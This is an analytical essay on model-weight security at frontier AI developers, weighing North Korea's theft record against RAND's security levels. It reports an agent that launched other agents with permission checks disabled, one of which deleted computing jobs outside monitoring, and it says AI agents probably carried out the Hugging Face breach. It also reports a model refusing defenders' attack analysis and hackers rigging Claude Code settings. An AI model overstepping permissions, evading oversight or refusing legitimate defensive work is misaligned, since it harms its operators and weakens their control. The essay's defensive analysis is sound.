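These are real advantages over what Binance had in place, but it is unclear how large they are in practice. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten measures and removed them from the public report, along with any indication of which six they concern. Removing them makes sense, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the rule about approved programs covers every researcher's laptop or only some of them.

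### How many people can reach the weights?

The chance that deception works depends heavily on how many people have the access a thief wants. If each person with access has a 1% chance of falling for a campaign, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 falls for it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 500 people, the chance is more than 99%.

Developers' security seems to have been poor at first and then improved. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine the weights to data centres. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to replace permanent access with temporary access that another employee has to approve. By May 2025 it described the number of employees who might be able to steal a model as "relatively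 small", without giving a figure.

Far more people can use the models than can read the weights. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to Claude models without the usual filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious thing in the August risk report. Only the vendors vetted these workers. The workers could query the models but not copy them, so their access matters less for model theft than one might expect from the number of people.

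But attackers can still get in through vendors, as the thieves who robbed DMM Bitcoin did through Ginco. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. These included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hadn't released to the general public and which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody reached the weights. That was a quick response, but the two weeks of access before it matter more in judging the risk from a thief who tries not to be noticed.

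### Does working fast make developers easier to rob?

Frontier developers compete to release better models every few months, and strict security slows research. Thiergart thinks AI companies would face "prohibitive productivity costs" if they divided up information as strictly as secret government programmes do. These companies also employ many foreign engineers and can't wait for the American government's slow security clearance process. Cryptocurrency exchanges are in a hurry too, but they can keep the software around their wallets fairly stable, whereas AI researchers constantly run new code on the models themselves.

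Anthropic's experience with isolated networks shows how hard this trade-off is. In May 2026 it said that, after early discussions, it doubted such networks would be feasible within one or two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, partly to measure how much the security would slow people down. It hadn't focused on the physical security that such a system would also need. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon, which would be stronger protection than Binance is known to have had around its hot wallets.

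AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, add a risk that most companies are still learning to manage. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started several others with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the employee's use of AI or the extra agents, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared.

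This was probably an accident. It is worrying mainly because the Binance thieves used an internal AI tool to take over two engineers' computers. Someone who controlled the Anthropic employee's computer might have been able to give the same agents more harmful instructions, and might not have deleted anything that would reveal the intrusion. Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of sensitive computers, and it aims to move towards complete records of its AI development by January 2027.

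Developers also depend on many outside companies. Their models run in several companies' data centres, and Anthropic expects the number of places a thief could attack to grow as it adds computers from providers whose security varies. Bybit lost its coins through one supplier's laptop. A developer that spreads its weights across several providers has more suppliers through which a thief could get in, and it can't fix their security itself.

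### Who pays when the weights are stolen?

An exchange has a direct reason to protect its coins. Binance used its own money to replace what its customers lost, so the company bore most of the loss. An AI developer can keep selling access to its model after a theft. It would be embarrassed and might lose customers to a foreign competitor, but much of the harm could fall on other people, such as the victims of a hacker who uses the stolen model without restrictions.

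A sensible company can spend too little on security because it doesn't bear all the harm a theft would do. Suppose $100 million of extra security would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 5%, and a theft would cost the developer $1 billion. The security would save the developer $50 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also do $9 billion of harm to everyone else, the average saving would be $500 million in total, and society would want the developer to spend the money.

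There are reasons to think developers care about more than their own losses. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that protecting weights was "where we're putting the most amount of security resources", and that the company worried less about its intellectual property than about the technology reaching the wrong people. Developers with government customers or large investors also stand to lose much more from a theft than the cost of training one model.

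Even so, a strong financial motive to prevent theft didn't keep Binance from being breached. Exchanges also find out quickly when their defences have failed, because they notice the missing coins. AI developers get less of this useful feedback.

The incentive to attack may be growing faster than the incentive to defend. Anthropic expects weight theft to become relatively more attractive as tighter customer checks and defences against distillation block other ways of obtaining a model's abilities. A developer that closes off distillation therefore has more need to protect its weights.

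### North Koreans on the payroll

An AI developer is an obvious place for one of North Korea's fake remote workers to apply. According to ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* (2026), members of Famous Chollima back up their deepfakes with stolen passports and driving licences. Once hired, they sometimes copy the company's data, and when caught, they often threaten to publish it unless the company pays.

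CrowdStrike's most quoted finding is that Famous Chollima accounted for 47% of attacks on the technology sector, but press accounts differ on what this is a percentage of. ARY News gives two versions in one article. In the first, North Koreans were behind about half of all "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at American technology companies, in which a person operates inside the network instead of relying on automated malware. In the second, the group carried out 47% of state-backed activity against the sector between April 2025 and May 2026.

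The difference is large if most intruders are criminals. Suppose there were 1,000 hands-on intrusions and states were behind 200 of them. In the first version, North Koreans carried out about 500 of the 1,000, and in the second, Famous Chollima carried out 94. The narrower version is safer to rely on.

Neither version is much evidence about frontier developers. The technology sector includes thousands of companies, so the figure could be 47% even if North Koreans had never got into any of the handful that train frontier models.

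In June 2025, American prosecutors described a scheme in which North Korean IT workers used stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. One participant, working from abroad, gained access to files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included technical data that American law forbids companies to export without permission. Developing AI-powered equipment differs from training a frontier model, but the case shows that the scheme can yield guarded technical information as well as salaries.

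A planted worker would be a state-compromised insider, which Anthropic excludes from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop. Some of the company's ordinary measures should still help. A new employee who needs a colleague's approval to access the weights can't quietly copy them in his first week, and a company that meets candidates in person will catch many impostors. The vendors that supply workers to developers may be easier to fool, since they hire many more people for less sensitive jobs. A North Korean hired that way would probably start with access to a model or to training data, but not to the weights.

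### What the Axios attack reached at OpenAI

North Korean malware has already run in OpenAI's automated systems, if Google's attribution is right. It arrived through Axios, a free package that programmers use to let their software communicate over the web. Axios gets more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

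In late March 2026, hackers took over an Axios maintainer's account and used it to publish two poisoned versions of the software. Both installed a hidden second package that opened a back door on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Google's threat intelligence group blamed a North Korean hacking group it calls UNC1069, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026).

On 31 March, an automated process that OpenAI uses to prepare its Mac apps downloaded one of the poisoned versions and ran it. The process had access to a certificate that Macs use to check that apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), which doesn't mention North Korea, says the malware probably failed to steal the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate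 anyway and hired an outside firm to help investigate.

OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data, its internal systems or its intellectual property, or that they had altered its software. It also said that passwords and the keys customers use to access its models were unaffected. So the incident doesn't show that North Korea came close to obtaining OpenAI's model weights. The finding of no evidence is the victim's own, as it was in Binance's first account of its breach, but an independent firm joined OpenAI's investigation early on and the malware had run in a fairly contained environment.

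Hackers could still have used the certificate in another attack, to make malware look like a genuine OpenAI app. A fake version of Codex with a valid certificate would have been a good way to fool engineers looking for an AI coding tool, as the Binance engineer was in June, including engineers at other AI developers.

The cause was an ordinary mistake in the settings. OpenAI had told the process to use whatever version of a component currently carried a certain label, instead of one exact version. It also hadn't set a minimum age for new packages, which would have delayed their installation and given other people time to discover malicious ones. Binance had the same sort of basic weaknesses, though the consequences at OpenAI were much milder.

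OpenAI then sped up its work on these protections, including the waiting period. It still had to replace certificates again after a later supply-chain attack, possibly by different hackers (OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*). It again found no evidence that anyone had altered its published software.

The Axios attack showed that hackers could get code running at a leading AI developer without deceiving any of its employees. To reach the weights, they would still have needed to get past much stronger protections, which OpenAI's statement doesn't describe. But the attack doesn't count as a failed North Korean campaign against OpenAI, because the hackers poisoned a package that a huge number of organisations use and may not have known in advance that OpenAI was one of them. A campaign like the one against Binance would have continued once the code was running.

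## If states can steal frontier models, why is no such theft publicly known?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a state stealing a frontier developer's model weights. If China, and perhaps Russia, could carry out such a theft, the lack of a known case needs an explanation.

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A language model from Meta appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. Nobody seems to have attributed either leak to a state, and a spy would have kept the copy secret. Both leaks apparently came from people who already had a copy, since Meta had shared its model with researchers and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers.

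There are four plausible explanations for why no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model, and they affect the argument from North Korea's record differently.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What it would mean for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| A theft happened, but nobody noticed it or nobody disclosed it | News of it years later, if ever | A state has already succeeded |
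| A state tried and failed | Reports of blocked intrusions at developers | Success may be harder than North Korea's record suggests |
| No state has seriously tried | State hackers busy with other targets | The chance of an attempt is lower, but the chance of success is unaffected |
| Cheaper routes were enough | Heavy use of those routes, and more interest in theft where they are closed | The same, but only while the cheaper routes stay open |

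More than one of these could be true. China might have found a cheaper route while Russia was busy with Ukraine, for example.

### Would a theft become public?

A large cryptocurrency theft is very hard to keep secret, because anyone can see the transfers on a public ledger and customers want their money back. North Korea's record is long partly because its victims couldn't hide their losses. When someone copies a developer's model weights, however, the developer still has the file and its customers notice nothing.

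The public would learn of a model theft only if the developer noticed the intrusion, discovered that the intruders had copied the weights, and it or someone else disclosed the theft. If the chances of those steps were 50%, 70% and 60%, only 21% of thefts would become public.

The chance that a theft becomes public could be low, since RAND's experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of never had. But those were the most elaborate operations, and an intrusion like the one at Binance may be more likely to become public. Many of them were probably also attacks on governments, which can keep secrets more easily than a company with investors, customers and employees who might talk to journalists.

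Some technology companies disclose breaches quickly. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced one within days. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the attackers reached internal datasets and credentials over a single weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI later found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. A patient spy would leave far fewer traces, so even a developer willing to disclose a theft might never notice one.

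### How much does the silence prove?

Let *p* be the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, as judged before taking the silence into account. Let *q* be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If no theft has become public, then:

chance of a past theft = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that a theft happened and stayed secret. The bottom is the chance of hearing nothing, whether or not a theft happened. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 20%, the result is 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26%. If *q* is 80%, it is 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8%.

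| Chance of a past theft before considering the silence | If 20% of thefts become public | If 50% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

The lack of publicly known thefts is therefore strong evidence against theft only if most thefts become public. Someone who already thought a theft was likely, and who accepts what RAND's experts said, has little reason to change their mind.

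The value of *q* also depends on how long ago the theft happened. If 10% of thefts become public within a year and 40% within three years, the lack of public reports would lower a 30% chance of theft to about 28% for a theft one year ago and about 20% for one three years ago. It is therefore stronger evidence that the models of 2023 were not stolen, though few people would want to steal them now, than that current models have not been.

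The lack of publicly known thefts is even weaker evidence about what states can do. Suppose a state seems equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of success against a developer, or weak, with a 20% chance, and there is a 50% chance that it has already mounted a serious campaign. If a fifth of thefts become public, the chance of a publicly known theft is 8% if the state is strong and 2% if it is weak. Hearing of none lowers the chance that the state is strong only from 50% to 48%. Even if four-fifths of thefts become public, that chance falls only to 42.5%.

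### A failed attempt, or no attempt?

Developers may have stopped states from stealing weights without the public hearing of it, because a company has even less reason to announce an attack that did no harm than one that succeeded. Some developers might still have disclosed failed attempts, as Binance did when it reported 57 blocked attacks. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the most detailed reports of its kind, covers seven kinds of misuse of Claude but not attacks on Anthropic's own network.

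It is also plausible that no state has seriously tried. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely carry out their most highly resourced operations, because each needs a dedicated team and tools made for the target. States also want to use these operations against foreign governments, armies and weapons makers, and frontier models have only recently become useful enough to take priority. Another reason to wait is that exposure could damage a state's diplomatic relations.

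One Russian campaign gives some idea of what state hackers have been doing instead. Anthropic describes a group that it links to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state hackers who broke into Microsoft executives' email in 2023. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from one victim, then spent several days working out how the system was built.

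The hackers collected hundreds of gigabytes in all, about the size of a compressed frontier model, though the data came from many victims. They evidently know how to steal proprietary technology, and they chose to steal it from drone makers. But this is one group, and Anthropic could see only the part of its work that involved Claude.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Until Anthropic intervened, the Russian group used Claude over the internet to write malware, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen data. It didn't need to steal the model to do this.

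Chinese AI companies have trained their own models on Claude's answers. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

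By September these numbers looked small, because Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Its published counts for five of the companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, although they cover different periods. Moonshot also passed some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved at least part of the conversations to train its models.

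Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

American officials think this copying is central to how the Chinese companies compete. The FBI and two other agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on 8 September, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. If that is right, the companies had found a way to get much of what they wanted that was much easier than hacking in to steal the models.

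China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports limits on selling them chips. But three American developers independently reported the same practice, so it is very likely happening on a large scale.

It is harder to say how well these answers substitute for the weights. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a company gains from distillation. RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a developer because its study covers mimicry of a model as well as theft of the file. Chinese companies have already done something like stealing a frontier model many times by that broad standard, but not by the standard used for *s*, since they obtained an imitation and never broke into a developer's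 network.

The companies' reactions when Anthropic blocked them support the idea that they take the easiest route available. When Anthropic banned one set of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When Fable's stronger safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and one from another American developer, which they judged less well protected. As long as a company can easily query at least one good model, it has little reason to risk breaking into a data centre.

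But a company's needs differ from a spy agency's, and distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it hasn't opened to the general public. A state that wanted one of those models would have to get access some other way.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Theft through an employee can also require few resources. The best-known case involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer charged by American prosecutors in 2024. He began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Press accounts put the number of files at more than 500 or more than 1,000, depending on which stage of the case they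 cover. None of these accounts mentions model weights.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese company had meanwhile offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded another, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

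In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. But Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a federal judge threw out the espionage part of the conviction on 20 August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for stealing the trade secrets.

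The US State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) counts five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The case therefore suggests that an employee could take valuable AI technology for months without his employer stopping him, but it is poor evidence that the Chinese state has stolen from an AI developer. The public learned of Ding's uploads almost two years after the first one, and only because prosecutors brought charges. His files were much smaller than a frontier model, so a copy of the weights would have been easier to notice if someone was watching how much data left.

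### Are the weights worth the trouble?

The main argument against stealing weights is that models go out of date quickly. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to Just Security. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average, and a thief who copied a model slowly over that long might end up with something Chinese companies had already matched. Copying faster could yield a more current model but might be easier to detect. The present gap may differ from the seven-month average, which may be short partly because of distillation.

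Several Chinese companies also release their weights for anyone to download. When Hugging Face investigated its July breach, a commercial frontier model refused to analyse the attack data because it couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from Zhipu that it could run on its own servers. A hacker who mainly wants a capable model with fewer restrictions could do the same. Banerjee thinks some states might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts the weights are worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

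Selling a stolen model could also reveal the theft. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any model it suspected of being a copy. A Chinese company that offered a stolen model to the public would run this risk, whereas an intelligence agency that kept the model to itself would be much safer. Developers would tighten their security after discovering a theft, so a state might get only one chance and save it for a better model. Banerjee raises this possibility but suspects that thieves would get many chances because security is so hard.

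Stolen weights, however, give the thief the model itself instead of an imitation, and they don't require more training. This matters for China, which has about 14% of the world's high-end AI computing power, compared with about 74% for the United States, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. A state short of chips might prefer a finished model to millions of answers that it still has to train on.

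States have the strongest reason to steal a developer's most capable model when the developer keeps it to itself. Nobody outside can distil such a model, and by definition no open model has caught up with it. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. If a state stole it seven months before its own companies caught up, it could in principle do 35 months of ordinary research in those seven months. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, and a shortage of chips would probably reduce the gain a great deal. Still, a state could have good reason to steal such a model even if it had little reason to steal the models of 2023.

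## What security does this minimum call for, and is it rising?

An AI developer needs at least security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale, and probably parts of SL4, to stop attacks like those North Korea has already carried out. The exact level depends on which of RAND's attack categories North Korea's best operations belong to, and RAND's 2024 report doesn't classify them.

### Where do North Korea's best operations belong?

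The size of the known Binance campaign supports a rating of OC3. It lasted about five months, and TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, which is close to OC3's limit of ten experienced professionals working for several months. The hackers relied on deception and stolen credentials, methods also available to a first-rate criminal gang. If the campaign involved nothing more than this, a system at SL3 should usually stop them.

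The case for OC4 rests on the support those dozen people could draw on. Their government shields them from arrest, and sister units share malware with them and have used zero-days. Binance's co-founder thinks the hackers may have targeted 1,000 or more employees, which would be a lot of work for a dozen people. RAND says OC4 includes operations by "many of the world's leading state-sponsored groups", which seems to describe TraderTraitor. On this reading, a developer needs SL4.

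These two positions are closer than they look. RAND calls its categories thresholds along a continuum, and each definition is an upper limit. An operation that slightly exceeds the OC3 limit therefore counts as OC4, even though OC4 extends to 100 people working for a year. The Binance theft could be at the top of OC3 or the bottom of OC4.

North Korea also arguably has no single place on the scale because its abilities are so uneven. The last column below is a rough judgment, not RAND's.

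| What the operation has | North Korea at its best | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at deceiving engineers | Years of practice on hundreds of targets | OC4 |
| Protection from arrest | A government that denies everything and hands nobody over | OC4 |
| Zero-days | Some, mostly known from espionage | Between OC3 and OC4 |
| People and time | About a dozen people for five months at Binance | Top of OC3 |
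| Intercepted communications and physical break-ins | Little public sign of either in its thefts | OC3 |

This third view fits the evidence best. It implies SL3 as a base, with SL4 measures where North Korea is strongest. For engineers' computers, RAND's SL4 measures include strictly limiting which programs can run and using machines about as restricted as a Chromebook, a laptop that does little beyond running a web browser. North Korea has had the most practice attacking engineers' computers, and these would be the weakest point of a developer that reached SL3 but let its engineers run any program they liked.

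### Failing the test and passing it

North Korea's methods make a useful test because so many of them are public. A developer that can't stop them should not expect to stop China, which can copy them or use methods of its own. But a developer learns much less about its defenses against China from passing this test than from failing it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its defences would stop neither North Korea nor China, a 35% chance that they would stop only North Korea, and a 15% chance that they would stop both. If the defences fail the test of stopping North Korea, only the first possibility is left. If they pass, the other two remain, in the ratio 35 to 15. The chance that they would stop China then doubles from 15% to 30%, but China would still probably succeed.

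The example ignores a fourth possibility, that a developer would stop China but not North Korea. This is unlikely, because the developer's only serious weakness would have to be one that North Korea exploits unusually well, such as engineers who trust recruiters.

If an engineer runs a malicious coding test, the attackers compromise the engineer's laptop, but the developer should be counted as failing only if they could go on to copy the model's weights.

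Meeting this minimum still leaves three large gaps. One is defense against an attacker with a large stock of zero-days, who can keep getting past barriers when an attacker with only one might be stopped at the second. RAND gives this as a reason for requiring four independent layers of security at SL4, compared with two at SL3.

Another gap is planted or recruited staff. Meeting applicants in person may catch impostors, but not a real engineer who agrees to help an intelligence agency. The third gap is physical access, which accounts for seven of RAND's 38 ways to attack a developer. Some are unusual, such as an armed break-in, but others are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. North Korea's hackers work remotely, so they rarely test whether a visitor could plug in such a cable.

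RAND treats many attack methods as separate paths to a model's weights, so good defences in one area don't make up for gaps in another. A developer that blocked every path North Korea has used would still have to check the rest.

### Using the record in planning

An AI developer's security team can run exercises based on the routes North Korea is known to have taken, including some less famous than the Binance one. The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026) describes a 2025 theft of millions of dollars from a cryptocurrency organisation, which Google attributes to TraderTraitor with moderate confidence. The hackers persuaded a software developer to download a file for a supposed open-source project. The developer seems to have downloaded it on a personal device, then sent it to a work computer over AirDrop, Apple's wireless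 file-sharing feature, and opened it in an AI-assisted code editor.

The hackers moved from the work computer into the organisation's cloud systems, probably through sessions that were already logged in. They obtained the credentials of a powerful automated account, and later a database password the organisation had stored insecurely. A company that watched only its email and its own laptops would have missed the start of this attack.

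Fake software packages are another route. The Korea Herald's *N. Korean hackers use fake coding tools to steal company secrets* reports that the security firm JFrog found six malicious packages in a popular code library, made to look related to a genuine package with about 295,000 weekly downloads. JFrog linked them to Lazarus. The malware ran when a programmer used the package, not during installation, so it avoided a new protection that blocks malicious installation scripts. A developer that had adopted this protection after the Axios attack might have wrongly thought it was safe.

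| Documented route | What the rehearsal should find out |
|---|---|
| Fake interview and coding test | Can an engineer with access to important systems run an unapproved program? |
| File sent from a personal device | Does anything check files that don't arrive by email or download? |
| Fake or poisoned software package | How soon after publication can a new package run inside the company? |
| Compromised supplier | Which outside companies' engineers could reach the weights, or someone who can? |

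One of these deceptions will eventually work, so the more informative exercise starts after one has. The security team gives testers control of one engineer's computer and asks them to get a decoy file, as large as the real weights, out of the company. At SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, and recommends testing by an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. At SL4, it also recommends regular attempts to take the weights themselves.

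The team can then list which defenses still protect the weights once the laptop is compromised. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If attackers get past each layer 30% of the time, they get past two layers 9% of the time, four 0.8% of the time and eight less than 0.01% of the time.

But this works only if the layers are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attackers take over an administrator's account that opens every layer at once. Their overall chance of getting through is then about 14% against two layers, 6% against four and 5% against eight. Past four layers, finding and removing that account would help far more than adding layers.

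A clean result in these exercises is only modest evidence of security. Testers with a 26% chance of success in each exercise would still fail ten times in a row in about one case in twenty, so even ten clean exercises can't rule out a one-in-four chance of theft with much confidence. Real attackers may also be better than the testers.

RAND generally advises developers to get one level working well before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it says a developer that needs to climb several levels within a few years should start early on the slowest measures. Many frontier developers seem to be in that position, since they are probably near SL3 and need SL4 to defend against China's ordinary operations. Some SL4 measures may require changes to how data centres are set up, so a developer that finishes SL3 before starting on them could lose years.

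### Can any company hold off a top-priority state operation?

RAND's experts disagreed deeply about SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority state operations (OC5). At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But the measures it proposed for SL5 exclude any that would need new research or might turn out to be infeasible, so in its view engineers could build what is missing. It thinks developers will probably need help from national security agencies.

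The pessimists have several good reasons. A state can spend years and up to $1 billion on one target, and RAND gives many examples of states that used new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. A developer can't test its defences against a method it has never heard of. SL5 also requires measures a commercial company would hate, such as a completely isolated network and software written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier. Under competitive pressure, a company might adopt a weaker substitute and persuade itself that it was equivalent.

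The optimists can reply that the developer designs the building where the weights are kept. The weights are a very large file, so a strict limit on outgoing data, enforced in hardware, could stop even a highly skilled intruder from removing them in a useful time. Secret methods of breaking into computers would do little to get around such a limit.

The difficulty also depends on what "hold off" means. If it means that a two-year campaign would fail at least 80% of the time, the chance of theft must stay below about 1% a month, against some of the best hackers in the world. But a developer may not need two years. If rivals catch up with a model in seven months, delaying its theft by a year protects most of its value.

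The pessimists are probably right about models that millions of customers use, because those have to stay connected. RAND's SL5 measures keep weights on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND says more research is needed before models in production could meet the standard. The optimists have a better case for a model that a developer uses only internally, which may be the one a state most wants to steal. But their case holds only if the developer accepts the inconvenience of isolation while it is racing to use the model.

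### Is AI raising the minimum?

North Korea's hackers now use AI heavily, but the clearest evidence concerns their less skilled groups. In *Inside Lazarus*, a report by the security firm Expel, Hutchins (2026) describes a group he calls HexagonalRodent, the apparent offshoot of Famous Chollima that offers software developers fake jobs. The group used ChatGPT and the AI coding tool Cursor, built fake company websites with an AI design service, and invented whole leadership teams with AI-generated portraits. AI wrote two of its new hacking tools entirely, which Hutchins could confirm because the hackers accidentally leaked some of their prompts.

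The group got impressive results from basic work. The hackers accidentally exposed a database listing 2,726 infected systems and 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets. The wallets the group collected in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. The database also suggests that the group has about 31 members in six teams, or one for every 88 infected systems.

Nobody knows how much of the $12 million the group stole. Hardware devices protected many of the wallets, and Hutchins could trace money from only 13 of them to an address North Korea is known to control. OpenAI also played down ChatGPT's part, saying it had seen limited use and no new capabilities. Even the full $12 million would be about 0.2% of the Binance theft.

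HexagonalRodent therefore suggests that AI has made North Korea's less skilled hackers more capable, but not its best ones. Help Net Security concludes that AI lowered the barrier to entry for the group's members. But the group mostly robs individuals, and Hutchins saw no attempt to move through a company's network, which someone stealing model weights would have to do. He had argued that AI was unlikely to make malware much easier to write, because it would tend to reproduce well-known techniques that security products already detect. He now thinks he was partly wrong, mainly because most of the group's victims have no such products on their personal computers.

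Weak groups can still help strong ones. On 9 March 2026, the group's malware infected someone with the same name as the developer of a code editor extension. Nine days later, researchers revealed that hackers had used the extension to spread malware. Hutchins suspects that the group just happened to find useful credentials among those it had stolen. Having infected thousands of programmers, the group will sometimes come across one who works somewhere important, and it could pass that access to a stronger group.

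Kimsuky, the espionage group, is at an earlier stage. Besides the AI models on its servers, Genians found speech-recognition software and components for building AI agents. One hacker wrote a question in Korean about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's security software, translated it with Google Translate and entered it into ChatGPT. Genians judges that the group is still researching and learning, and found no sign that it had trained its own model. Kimsuky still breaks in much as it did before. NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks* cautions that nobody could independently verify these findings.

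If Genians is right, Kimsuky may benefit most from being able to search what it steals. For example, it could search messages stolen from an AI developer for the names of people who can approve access to the weights.

The abuse of coding assistants that Google reported in November 2026 is more worrying for AI developers, because it took place inside companies' networks. Google blames the suspected North Korean group behind it for the Axios attack too, according to *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (Bureau of AI, 2026). According to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), the hackers posed as recruiters and led employees of cryptocurrency firms to fake meeting pages, with instructions to run a "diagnostic" program to fix a problem with the call. The hackers then changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant,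 in the firms' shared code. Any colleague who later opened that code with the assistant downloaded a back door.

With this method, hackers who deceive one employee can infect many computers without deceiving anyone else. It relies on a tool that the victims had installed, so the danger has grown partly because companies work differently now, not only because North Korea's hackers have improved. AI developers' security teams could add the method to their rehearsals by asking who reviews changes to shared settings.

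The same Google update described a server with an AI system set up to look for software flaws and attack them automatically. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) presents this as separate from the North Korean activity, so it is not evidence of what North Korea can do.

Reports that AI helped North Korea rob Binance are unconfirmed. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that experts who spoke to Bloomberg believe the hackers may have used AI to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. The experts infer this from the complexity and precision of recent attacks, which skilled people could also have achieved without AI. Binance did say that the hackers misused one of its internal AI tools, but this doesn't show that they planned the theft with their own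 AI models.

The size of the theft doesn't settle whether the minimum is rising either. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said that North Korea had stolen roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined. But the amount stolen depends on how much the victim had within reach as well as on the thieves' skill. The methods used at Binance were mostly ones North Korea had used before.

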